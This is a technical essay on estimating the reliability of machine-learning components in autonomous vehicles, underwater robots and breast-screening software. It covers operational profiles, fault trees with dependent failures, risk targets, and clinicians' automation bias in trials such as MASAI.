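# Operational profiles and reliability assessment for machine-learning-enabled autonomous and medical systems

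## Reliability, operational profiles and learned components: the basic terms

Reliability assessment estimates how often a system will fail in use. Engineers developed its software methods through work on telephone exchanges, spacecraft and the shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. They now have to apply these methods to learning-enabled systems, in which at least one component is trained on data instead of written to a full specification. Examples include driverless cars that recognise pedestrians, underwater robots that steer by camera, and programs that mark suspected tumours on scans. Before such a system goes into use, somebody has to decide whether it fails rarely enough. Developers in safety-critical industries often justify that decision in an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe or reliable enough for a stated use. Much of the argument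 depends on a failure probability, which is meaningful only once the assessor has defined what counts as a failure and how the system will be used.

### Failures, faults and demands

*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, defines a failure as the event in which a system stops delivering its intended service. A fault is whatever in the system causes the failure, such as a bug. Failures include more than wrong answers. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) also counts a correct response that arrives after its deadline as a failure.

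Reliability assessment counts failures rather than faults, because faults are hard to identify. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) point out that two teams can repair the same program in different ways and would then disagree about which faults it had, or how many. They prefer the term "failure region", meaning the set of inputs that a repair turns from failures into successes. Faults are even harder to identify in a neural network, because retraining changes many weights at once and no single line of code is at fault.

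Probability applies to software failures even though a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time, given the same internal state. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is because nobody knows in advance which inputs trigger failures or which inputs will arrive next. Both uncertainties also apply to a trained classifier with frozen weights.

A demand is one occasion on which the component or system must act correctly, such as one scan, one obstacle encounter or one trip. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. They treat each decision as a demand, rather than each camera or lidar sample that feeds into it. Successive readings in a control system are very similar, so Littlewood and Strigini often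 treat a long stretch of them as a single case. For a system that runs continuously, a failure rate per hour or per mile may fit better than a probability of failure per demand, but an assessor cannot convert one to the other without further assumptions.

A component that gives yes-or-no answers can raise an alarm or report a finding when nothing is there (a false positive), or miss something that is there (a false negative). Salako and Muhammad give each its own probability. Their illustrative log of 50,000 monitor decisions contains two of each, so both rates are 0.004%, but a needless intervention and a missed hazard affect the people in the car very differently. To classify the decisions, the assessor needs the ground truth, which is the correct answer for each input, and an oracle, which is the person or procedure that judges whether an outcome was a failure.

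### The failure probability and the operational profile

The failure probability per demand is the chance that a demand drawn at random from real use ends in failure. For a classifier, where a demand is one input, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, call it the probability of misclassification per input, or pmi, and define it as

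pmi = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

where x runs over every possible input. I(x) equals 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Op(x) is the probability density of x in actual use. The formula picks out the inputs that fail and adds up how much of the use falls on them, so a failing input that never turns up contributes nothing. Where the inputs form a list of separate cases, the integral becomes a sum. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, also give the quantity a plain frequency reading: it is the share of failures in an endless run of inputs drawn independently from that distribution.

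Software engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability of operating without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. This is easy to relate to the probability of failure on each demand, p, if demands are independent and p stays constant. The chance of getting through n demands without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor has to defend both assumptions.

The distribution Op is the operational profile. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories did most to turn it into a working method. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, describes it as a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used" and proposes allocating development and testing effort on that basis, so that the most-used functions get the most attention. Musa (1999) gives the example of a call-forwarding service. Voice calls answered by a subscriber without a pager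 have a probability of 0.18, the same calls unanswered 0.17, and fax calls 0.15, with the remaining operations bringing the total to 1. For a learned component, the profile is a distribution over images, scans or traffic situations instead of a list of operations, and is far harder to write down.

Vehicle engineers use a related concept, the operational design domain, which is easily confused with the operational profile. BSI's vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines it as the operating conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", including limits of geography, environment and time of day. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a system meant only for freeways, in daytime and good weather. The domain sets the limits of operation but doesn't specify how often each condition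 within them occurs, so *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an operational profile without the distribution. Two taxi firms can run the same car within the same design domain and have quite different profiles because one drives mostly at noon and the other mostly after midnight.

BSI (2023) has a separate term, target operational domain, for the real-world conditions a vehicle may meet where its operator deploys it, and notes that some of these may lie outside the design domain. An operational profile limited to the design domain would leave out the demands that arise in those outside conditions.

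### Why reliability depends on use

Suppose an obstacle detector fails on 0.1% of daytime demands and 5% of night-time demands. Its overall failure probability is the average of the two rates, weighted by how much of the use falls in each:

- With a tenth of its use at night: 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.
- With half of its use at night: 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.55%.

Both operators use the same detector with identical weights, but the second sees more than four times as many failures per demand as the first. Over 100 independent demands, the first operator has about a 55% chance of seeing no failures, and the second about 8%. If the requirement were a failure probability below 1%, the detector would meet it only for operators with less than about 18% of their demands at night. The detector's reliability is therefore defined only for a specified use.

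These figures are invented, but the effect is familiar from ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini remark that operating systems have dramatically different profiles for different users, who therefore perceive very different reliabilities. The language model GPT-4o is an example with a trained model. It scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). Zhao (2026) reports in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that changing only the assumed mix of the two tasks substantially changed the model's inferred reliability. Those mixes were also illustrative, not measured from users.

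The figure that developers quote most often is held-out error, the share of wrong answers on labelled data that they did not use in training. It estimates the pmi only if the test data mirror real use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues warn that developers normally balance their training data so that the model does well on every category, and a test set held back from such data will be balanced too. With equal numbers of day and night images, our detector would have a held-out error of about 2.55%. This is much too high for the operator with a tenth of demands at night, and too low for the one with nine tenths at night, whose true figure is 4.51%.

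Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. The National Academies describe a medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. In the day and night example, only the mix of day and night changes, so an assessor who knows the new mix can reweight the two rates. If conditions at night change, for example because the new city has fog, the 5% no longer holds and reweighting does not help.

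### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate reliability

Testing serves two purposes, and results obtained for one are easy to misread as results for the other. In what Frankl and colleagues call debug testing, the tester looks for failures where they seem likely, in order to repair their causes. In operational testing, the tester draws demands at random from the operational profile and observes any failures, in order to estimate reliability. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice, where the instructor goes back over the manoeuvres the pupil does badly, and operational testing to the driving examination. For vehicles, scenario-based testing, which uses deliberately chosen and usually hard situations, is mostly debug testing.

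A failure rate measured on a set of hard cases applies only to that set. If the detector fails on 80 of 1,000 difficult night scenes, the 8% failure rate reflects how testers picked the scenes as much as how good the detector is. Testers can use that rate as evidence about reliability only if they know how their selection relates to real use and correct for it. Zhao mentions importance sampling, which tests failure-prone cases more often than they occur in real use and then reweights the outcomes.

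Counts of repaired faults are misleading in a similar way. The standard evidence is a study by E. N. Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults observed in them would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much.

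Operational testing tends to find the faults that matter most for reliability, because the chance of hitting a fault is proportional to how often it causes failures in use. Frankl and colleagues compared the two approaches mathematically and found that each produces the more reliable program after repair in some situations. Their model measures a fault's importance only by how often it causes failures, so a very rare failure that kills someone would count for almost nothing. An assessor who cares about harm therefore has to estimate the probability of dangerous failures separately.

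Only operational testing directly estimates how reliable a system is when testing stops. Debug testing can find many faults without providing that estimate.

### What training changes for the assessor

None of the definitions above depends on how a component came into being. Training does change how much an assessor can know about it.

A learned component has no full specification to check against. In the model that Frankl and colleagues use, a specification is a set of permitted input-output pairs, and a program fails when it produces a pair outside this set. Nobody can write such a set for a pedestrian detector, and the National Academies ask how one would even specify that an image contains a car. The data takes the place of a specification, but it is always incomplete because it cannot contain every combination of inputs. The assessor has to assume that the component responds smoothly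 between examples, so that an input between two known cases gets an output consistent with both. That assumption can be wrong even when the error rate shows no sign of it. For example, one classifier meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

Answers can also change when the input changes only slightly. Musa and Ackerman observed in 1989 that in ordinary software, too, one bit among thousands may separate an input that succeeds from one that fails. But a programmer can prevent many such cases by design. In Zhao's example, a calculator ignores spaces, so the same sum typed two ways gives one result. A programmer can't write a comparable rule for two photographs that look identical to a person, and a trained classifier may label them differently. Local robustness is the degree to which the answer stays the same for inputs close to a given input. Probabilistic robustness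 is the share of those nearby inputs, weighted by how likely they are, that keep the same answer. Neither guarantees that the answer is right. Dong and colleagues note that a classifier that outputs "dog" for everything is perfectly robust but quite unreliable. The property relevant to reliability is astuteness, the probability that an input drawn from a small region gets the correct answer.

Establishing ground truth takes a lot of work. For images, a person usually has to draw a box around each object and name it, and people make mistakes. Ground truth is even harder to establish for the vehicle monitor of Salako and Muhammad. When the monitor lets a manoeuvre proceed, analysts can often tell from later sensor records whether that was right. When it intervenes, it changes what happens next, so a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts then have to simulate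 what would have happened otherwise, and the simulation may be wrong. Even a low rate of labelling errors matters a good deal when failures are rare. In the log of 50,000 decisions with four failures, a labelling error rate of one in ten thousand would produce about five wrong labels, which is more than the number of failures.

Finally, the inputs have very many dimensions. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues demonstrate their method on inputs of just two numbers. They divide the input space into 250 × 250 = 62,500 small cells and treat each cell as having a single ground truth. With ten numbers per input and the same cell width, there would be about 10²⁴ cells. The number of dimensions becomes an obstacle when the assessor must write the profile down as a density, or wants to carry a result over from tested inputs to untested ones.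 But if the assessor can draw independent demands from real operation, the precision of the estimated failure rate depends on how many demands there are and how often they fail, not on the number of pixels in each. Dong and colleagues' conclusion that classical statistical methods need very large samples because the space is so large therefore seems too strong. Bayesian methods can make up for scarce test data with prior knowledge about the software, but Dong and colleagues find such knowledge hard to gather for learned components. Conservative Bayesian inference requires less prior knowledge. The assessor states only the few prior beliefs that evidence can justify, and reports the least favourable conclusion compatible with them.

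## Deciding what is assessed, what counts as failure and how rare it must be

A failure probability is specific to a unit, a kind of demand and a definition of failure. Changing any of these can change the figure a thousandfold, even if the neural network stays the same. Assessors therefore need to decide all three, along with the highest failure probability they would accept, before they look at test results.

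### Component, system or team

The narrowest unit of assessment is a single component, such as a classifier that labels images. It is the easiest unit to test because engineers can run it on stored images without a vehicle or a hospital. But as Dong and colleagues point out, a classifier can cause a physical mishap only as part of a larger system that acts on its output.

That larger system usually contains parts meant to catch the component's errors. In safety-argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe guards that monitor the environment and the system's health and behaviour. For instance, a car with a map of traffic lights could limit its speed whenever its camera fails to detect a light shown on the map. The car's failure rate then depends on the camera software, the map and the speed restriction together.

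In medicine, the unit assessed is often a clinician working with software. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three ways to use AI in screening: as an independent reader in place of one of two radiologists, as a triage tool that sorts examinations by likely risk, or as an assistant that gives advice before the radiologist decides. The same program could serve in all three roles, but the unit assessed would be different in each.

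How well a component performs alone can be a poor guide to how well people perform with it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use the language model GPT-4, now several generations old, had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. Tests of the model alone would have suggested a large benefit from giving it to doctors, but the trial found no measurable benefit. The component alone is the right thing to assess when nobody checks its answer, as with an autonomous system for diabetic eye disease that Sánchez also describes. In a trial with 900 people, that system detected 87.2% of cases with no specialist reviewing the images at the point of care.

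### One frame or one sighting

A camera may photograph the same obstacle dozens of times during one approach. The assessor can treat each frame as a separate demand or the whole sighting as a single demand.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses the example of an aircraft emergency braking system, adapted from earlier work by Dmitriev and colleagues. While the aircraft taxis, a neural network checks camera frames for No Entry signs. It has twelve frames in which to detect a sign early enough for the aircraft to stop. The software confirms the sign if the network detects it in any six or more of the twelve. Under the safety assessment, the software may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

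Suppose that the network misses the sign in any one frame with probability p, and that misses in different frames are independent. The software fails to confirm the sign if there are seven or more misses:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i frames out of twelve. With p = 0.1, the sum is about 0.00005, a quarter of the target maximum of 0.0002 (2 in 10,000), which it reaches at about p = 0.124. On these assumptions, a network can miss the sign in one frame out of ten and still meet the target, so Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10% per frame.

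The 10% limit on missed frames depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent from frame to frame. A hypothetical detector might miss 1% of frames in ordinary light but 80% when the sun is low behind the sign, which happens for one sign in a hundred. Its overall miss rate per frame would be 1.8%, well within the limit. But it would fail to confirm nearly every sign with the sun behind it, so it would miss about 1% of all signs, roughly fifty times the permitted rate.

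Pai acknowledges that successive frames from one camera are correlated, but argues that engineers may assume independence when they set the requirement, as long as they do not assume it when they verify that the system meets it. Verification must then use realistic sequences of frames and check both the whole-sign and single-frame requirements. An assessor who checked only single frames would pass the detector with the low-sun problem.

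The sighting is therefore usually the better demand for a reliability claim. In a traffic-light example from Bloomfield and colleagues, a detection system found every red light in its test data within 1.6 seconds, from at least 80 metres away. An engineer can compare that result directly with the car's stopping distance, which isn't possible with a percentage of frames. However, counting sightings gives a smaller sample, because Pai's twelve frames yield only one demand.

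### Which errors count

Some wrong answers do not affect safety. Dong and colleagues use a test problem from the rail company Siemens Mobility in which a classifier sorts points into two classes. If the points stood for traffic lights, labelling a red light green would be a safety-critical error, while labelling a green light red would only delay traffic.

The underwater robot that Dong and colleagues study is harder to judge. It inspects assets such as pipelines and cables. They want it to recognise every asset on its list, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from each asset and dock safely. Mistaking one asset for another might spoil the inspection without bringing the robot too close to anything. A wind farm's owner, the inspection company and the regulator would each weigh such an error differently. Besides misclassifying an object, the robot can fail to locate it, detect it in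 time or track it, but Dong and colleagues leave these three functions for future work. A test of the classifier alone would count a correct label as a success even if it arrived after the robot had passed its stopping point.

Pai's derivation covers only situations where a sign is present, so false alarms need a separate limit. Lowering the confirmation threshold from six frames to five would let the network miss up to about 17.7% of frames and still meet the target for missed signs, but it would also make false confirmations more likely. Pai plans to add false positives later and concedes that the present requirements are too optimistic without them.

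In medicine, a finding and the decision based on it can go wrong separately. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents (doctors in specialist training) assessed breast images while seeing AI risk estimates, some of them wrong. They gave each image a category on the standard BI-RADS scale and chose how to manage the patient. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. An assessor who counted only wrong categories as failures would have missed these cases.

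### From a hazard to a target for the component

Once the assessor knows which outcomes are unacceptable, they trace them back to the learned component. Dong and colleagues do this in three steps, starting with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a structured brainstorming method that chemical engineers developed and others have since applied to software. A team of specialists applies guide words such as "no", "too much" or "too late" to each flow of data or material in the system. Each combination of flow and guide word is a possible deviation from the design, and the team records its causes, consequences and mitigations.

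In the robot, one flow runs from object detection to path planning. The study lists misclassification as the cause under the guide word "wrong value". The consequences are erratic navigation, an unsafe distance to assets, collision and a failed inspection. The mitigations include acoustic guidance, a rule to keep the maximum safe distance when the classifier is uncertain, and a minimum classifier reliability for critical objects, which has no numerical value at this stage. The team then repeats the study because a mitigation may introduce safety properties of its own.

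A deviation can have several causes and several consequences, which makes it hard to turn the HAZOP table directly into a calculation. Dong and colleagues therefore write out chains of events. Judging by the robot's architecture, the chain for this hazard would run roughly as follows. The classifier mislabels an asset. The path planner uses the wrong label and plots a route too close to the asset. The controller follows the route, and the robot comes closer than the minimum safe distance.

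The last step is a fault tree, a diagram that joins all the chains leading to one unwanted outcome, the top event. The initial causes, called basic events, are at the bottom. Logic gates connect the levels. A failure continues upwards through an AND gate only if all the inputs occur, and through an OR gate if any one of them does. Engineers who know the probabilities of the basic events can calculate the probability of the top event. They can also start from a tolerable probability for the top event and try different probabilities for the events below it until they find a combination they can achieve. The probability assigned to "misclassification" is the component's target, and it later becomes a claim in the assurance case.

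Putting a learned component into such a tree departs from aviation practice. Pai explains that civil aviation sets numerical failure targets only for hardware. For software, the guidelines prescribe how rigorous the development process must be, depending on how severe the effects of a failure are. Pai nevertheless gives the sign detector a failure probability, defined the same way as the pmi.

### A small fault tree, and what happens when channels fail together

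Here is a much simplified tree for the robot, with invented numbers. The demand is one approach to an asset, and the top event is that the robot comes too close. Suppose the owner tolerates this in 5 of 10,000 approaches. There are three basic events:

- The classifier mislabels the asset in 1% of approaches.
- A monitor, which should make the robot keep its distance regardless of the label, fails to do so in 2% of approaches.
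- A fault in the thrusters or the controller pushes the robot too close in 0.01% of approaches, whatever the classifier and monitor do.

An AND gate joins the first two events, because a wrong label causes harm only if the monitor also fails. If the two events are independent, both occur with probability 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. An OR gate adds the thruster fault, bringing the total to about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000, which meets the robot's target.

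Now suppose that both the classifier and the monitor rely on seeing through the water, and that the water is murky in a tenth of approaches. In clear water the classifier fails 0.2% of the time and the monitor 0.5%. In murky water the figures are 8.2% and 15.5%. The overall rates are still exactly 1% and 2%, so separate tests of the two parts would give the same results as before. But the chance that both fail is now

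0.9 × 0.002 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.082 × 0.155 ≈ 0.00128

which is more than six times the earlier value. The calculation even assumes that the two fail independently within each kind of water. The dependence comes entirely from the shared bad conditions.

In the worst case, the monitor fails every time the classifier does, for example because it relies on the same wrong label. The table compares the three situations. Its last column shows the highest classifier error rate that would still meet the target if the monitor's failure rate on misclassified assets stayed the same.

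| Relation between classifier and monitor | Monitor's failure rate when the classifier is wrong | Robot too close, per 10,000 approaches | Classifier error rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2% | 3 | 2% |
| Both worse in murky water | 12.8% | 14 | 0.3% |
| Monitor always fails with the classifier | 100% | 101 | 0.04% |

The component's target thus varies by a factor of fifty depending on how often the monitor fails on approaches where the classifier is wrong, which tests of the component cannot measure. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of approaches, 10,000 test approaches would include only about 100 of these cases.

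Bloomfield and colleagues give a similar example with two object detectors that use different cameras and each find 85% of vehicles. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same vehicle about 2% of the time (0.15 × 0.15). If they always miss the same vehicles, the figure is 15% and the second detector adds nothing. Bloomfield and colleagues accept the 2% only with test results that demonstrate independence, and ask for more care when two algorithms share the same input. Fog or glare can affect two separate cameras at once, so I would not treat different hardware as sufficient evidence of independence.

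### How rare is rare enough

The robot's target of 5 in 10,000 was invented. A real target has to come from a rule about acceptable risk, and these rules differ between industries and countries.

In the United Kingdom the usual rule is that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A developer has to keep reducing the risk until further reduction would take unreasonable cost or effort. Bloomfield and colleagues treat this as a second condition, in addition to the risk being tolerable. For a learned component, they suggest considering measures such as combining several models, having the component monitor itself, or testing it more. They regard millions of miles of road testing as impracticable because of the time and cost. ALARP therefore helps to decide whether the robot should have a monitor, but the number at the top of the fault tree comes from the judgement about what risk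 is tolerable. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the public may tolerate less risk from an autonomous system than from a traditional one.

Other rules compare the new system with something that already exists. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, a principle known as GALE, for "globally at least equivalent". The US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires manufacturers of many medical devices to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Such comparisons avoid having to decide how much risk is acceptable in absolute terms. But they are only as informative as the data on the older product, and two devices can be equivalent without anyone knowing how often either fails. Another rule, minimum endogenous mortality, uses natural death rates as the reference point. A new system must not significantly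 increase the risk to the group of people least likely to die of natural causes.

In aviation, the allowed probability of a failure depends on how severe its effects are. In Pai's example, failure of the sign alert is classed as "minor", so its probability may be as high as 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. This classification depends on the choice of unit. Pilots look out for the signs themselves, and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. If the same network had to stop an aircraft with nobody watching, its failures would have more serious effects and it would need a stricter target.

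Dong and colleagues consider average human performance the most promising benchmark for many learning-enabled systems. Studies of self-driving cars have used targets ranging from as safe as human drivers to a hundred times safer, measured for instance in deaths per mile. The natural comparison for the underwater robot is with divers and the operators of remotely controlled vehicles. But there is little historical data on how often they come too close to an asset, so a target based on their performance can't yet be tested. Dong and colleagues urge manufacturers and operators to start collecting this data.

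Breast screening is much better documented, but even there the human baseline depends on which stage of the reading is measured. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* examined more than 250,000 mammograms from southern Denmark. The first radiologist to read each mammogram detected 63.7% of cancers. The full procedure that patients receive, with two readers and arbitration when they disagreed, detected 73.9%. A program that detected 70% would find more cancers than the first reader but fewer than the full procedure, so a program meant to replace the full procedure should be compared with it.

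### The clinician and the software as one unit

A clinician who checks a program's output is in the same position as the robot's monitor, with the added difficulty that the output affects how the clinician examines the case. The most direct way to assess the clinician and program is to test them together in normal use, as the Swedish randomised trial MASAI did for breast screening.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them detect suspicious areas. The trial therefore tested the software, the rule for assigning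 readers and the radiologists together.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for standard screening. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (the specificity). Sánchez cites an earlier analysis of the trial in which the radiologists' reading workload fell by about 44%.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the new method as "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly meets that criterion. The result is compatible with a real reduction in interval cancers,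 no change, or a modest increase.

The detection figure rose mostly because screening found more cancers, and less because fewer appeared afterwards. The figure is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. According to Sánchez, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If the interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the share detected would still have risen to about 78%. Some of the additional cancers may have been dangerous ones that radiologists caught early, but the rest may include cancers that would never have caused harm, and doctors call detecting these overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

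The failure rate here also depends on what counts as a demand. If a demand is a woman with cancer, the AI-supported service fails 19.5% of the time. Counting every woman who attends screening as a demand lowers the rate to about 0.16% for the same missed cancers, because few of the women have cancer.

MASAI shows that this arrangement worked well in one national programme with one AI system. It does not show what radiologists do when the software is wrong, because the overall figures combine those cases with the far more common ones where it is right. To study how image readers respond to errors, researchers have deliberately given them wrong advice.

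In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other forty, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Sánchez cautions against applying these figures to practice, since the software was imaginary, it was wrong far more often than real products, and no patient depended on the answers. These differences could have made the effect either larger or smaller than it would be in practice. For example, readers who see wrong advice in three cases out of ten might learn to distrust it more than readers who see it once in a hundred.

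Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. When the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable dropped from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

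A missing mark can also mislead readers. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers the software had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the software. In fault-tree terms, the monitor's failure rate on the component's misses rose from 29% to 61%. Multiplying the software's miss rate by the miss rate of unaided radiologists would therefore give only about half the actual rate at which both miss a cancer. The study was small and its test set had an unusually high number of software errors, so the size of the effect in ordinary screening is uncertain.

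People do not always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader saw a first opinion from either AI or a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because at the chosen threshold the AI raised more false alarms than human first readers did.

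There is also good reason to use both an AI system and a radiologist. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI system working alone with first-reading radiologists in the Danish screening population. With its threshold set to match the radiologists' specificity, the AI flagged 1,156 of the cancers detected by the screening programme, and the radiologists flagged 1,252. Of the cancers found only later, the AI flagged 117 and the radiologists 39. The first comparison is biased towards the radiologists, since their own readings helped to determine which cancers counted as detected. Even so, the totals are nearly equal and the AI and the radiologists flagged partly different cancers, so a well-designed combination could find more than either alone. The size of that benefit depends on what the radiologist does after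 seeing the AI's answer.

There is little evidence that training solves this problem. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

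Clinicians' ability to work without the software may also weaken with disuse. Budzyń and colleagues, whose work Sánchez reviews, studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy. In procedures done without AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% after. The comparison covered three months on either side and had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. An assessor who counts on clinicians to take over when the software is unavailable should still measure their unaided performance after they have become used to it, rather than rely on figures from before it was introduced.

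## Building the operational profile of a vehicle or robot

In the fault tree for the underwater robot, the classifier mislabelled 1% of assets, mostly because the water was murky in a tenth of approaches. The figure of a tenth was invented, but for a real robot the assessor has to find out how often the water is murky. A full operational profile needs many such frequencies, including those for combinations such as murky water at night.

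### From the design domain to a set of frequencies

The assessor can start from the operational design domain and add how often each of its conditions occurs. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) describes a road vehicle's domain with a few dimensions, such as rain, wind and time of day, and treats each combination of values as a separate situation. Three dimensions with two values each give eight situations. Ten dimensions with three values each would give 59,049, most of them without any data, so the assessor can use only a few dimensions.

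The variables worth including are those that change the failure probability. Suppose that the component fails with probability λᵢ in condition i, and that the assessor's figure for the share of that condition is wrong by Δpᵢ. The estimated failure probability is then wrong by

error = Σ Δpᵢ λᵢ

summed over all conditions. The shares must add up to 1, so the errors Δpᵢ add up to zero, and a wrong profile does no harm if the component fails equally often everywhere. But the robot's classifier fails on 0.2% of approaches in clear water and 8.2% in murky water. Overstating the share of murky water by five percentage points therefore raises the estimate by 0.05 × (8.2% − 0.2%) = 0.4 percentage points, from 1% to 1.4%.

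*Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020) notes that studies of ordinary software disagree about how much the profile matters. Musa found that, in 99.4% of configurations, the error in the reliability estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the profile. Chen and colleagues found that the error in the estimate grew linearly with the error in the profile. Both results fit the formula, in which the error in the estimate is always proportional to the error in the profile but stays small when failure rates differ little between conditions.

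Next, the assessor divides the logs into demands. Zhao and colleagues treat a long drive as a random sequence of concrete scenarios, each with its own values for variables such as speed, position and weather. To get such a sequence from a log, engineers need a written rule for where each demand begins and ends. For the robot, an approach might begin when an asset comes within ten metres and end when the robot leaves that range.

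Engineers then tag each demand with its conditions. Salako and Muhammad give an example of one set of conditions for their vehicle monitor: urban road, daytime, dry, junction with traffic lights, speed between 10 and 15 metres per second, software version 5.2. In their illustrative log, a car travelling at 14.9 metres per second speeds up to 15.1 for one decision, which falls outside this set, and then slows back into the range. Such boundaries are arbitrary, so the assessor should check that moving them slightly makes little difference to the result.

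Counting the tagged demands gives the frequency of each condition. Pietrantuono and colleagues express the uncertainty in these frequencies with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. It has one parameter for each condition, which works like a count of past observations. A condition's expected share is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, and each new observation of the condition adds 1 to its parameter.

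Suppose that an expert expects murky water on 10% of the robot's missions, and the assessor gives this opinion the weight of 50 missions. The parameters start at 45 for clear water and 5 for murky. If the robot then meets murky water on 40 of 200 missions, the parameters become 205 and 45. The expected share of murky missions is then 45/250 = 18%, with a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 23%. If every mission has the same number of approaches, the classifier's estimated failure probability rises from 1% to about 1.6%. Uncertainty about the share of murky missions alone gives this estimate a range of 1.2% to 2.0%.

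Combinations of conditions need their own counts. Herd and colleagues describe a shortcut, multiplying the frequencies of the separate dimensions, but it works only if the dimensions are independent. If 2% of drives encounter fog and 10% take place at dawn or dusk, multiplying gives 0.2% for the two together. But if half of the foggy drives take place at dawn or dusk, the real figure is 1%, five times as high.

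### What each source of data leaves out

A fleet's own logs are the data closest to the planned use, provided that the vehicles already run the same service. Dong and colleagues expect the profile to be easier to obtain for self-driving cars than for many other systems, because road tests have produced millions of miles of data. However, the logs leave out places and conditions in which the fleet does not drive, such as heavy snow if the company suspends service in it. If the company saves only the minutes around each hard braking, the logs also leave out most ordinary driving.

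In naturalistic driving studies, researchers put instruments in ordinary people's cars. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar American field trial, the Safety Pilot, which recorded vehicle data ten times a second alongside video. Analysts later added the road geometry, manoeuvre, lighting and weather. Such data show how traffic behaves around human drivers, which may differ from how it behaves around an automated car. They also contain few serious crashes.

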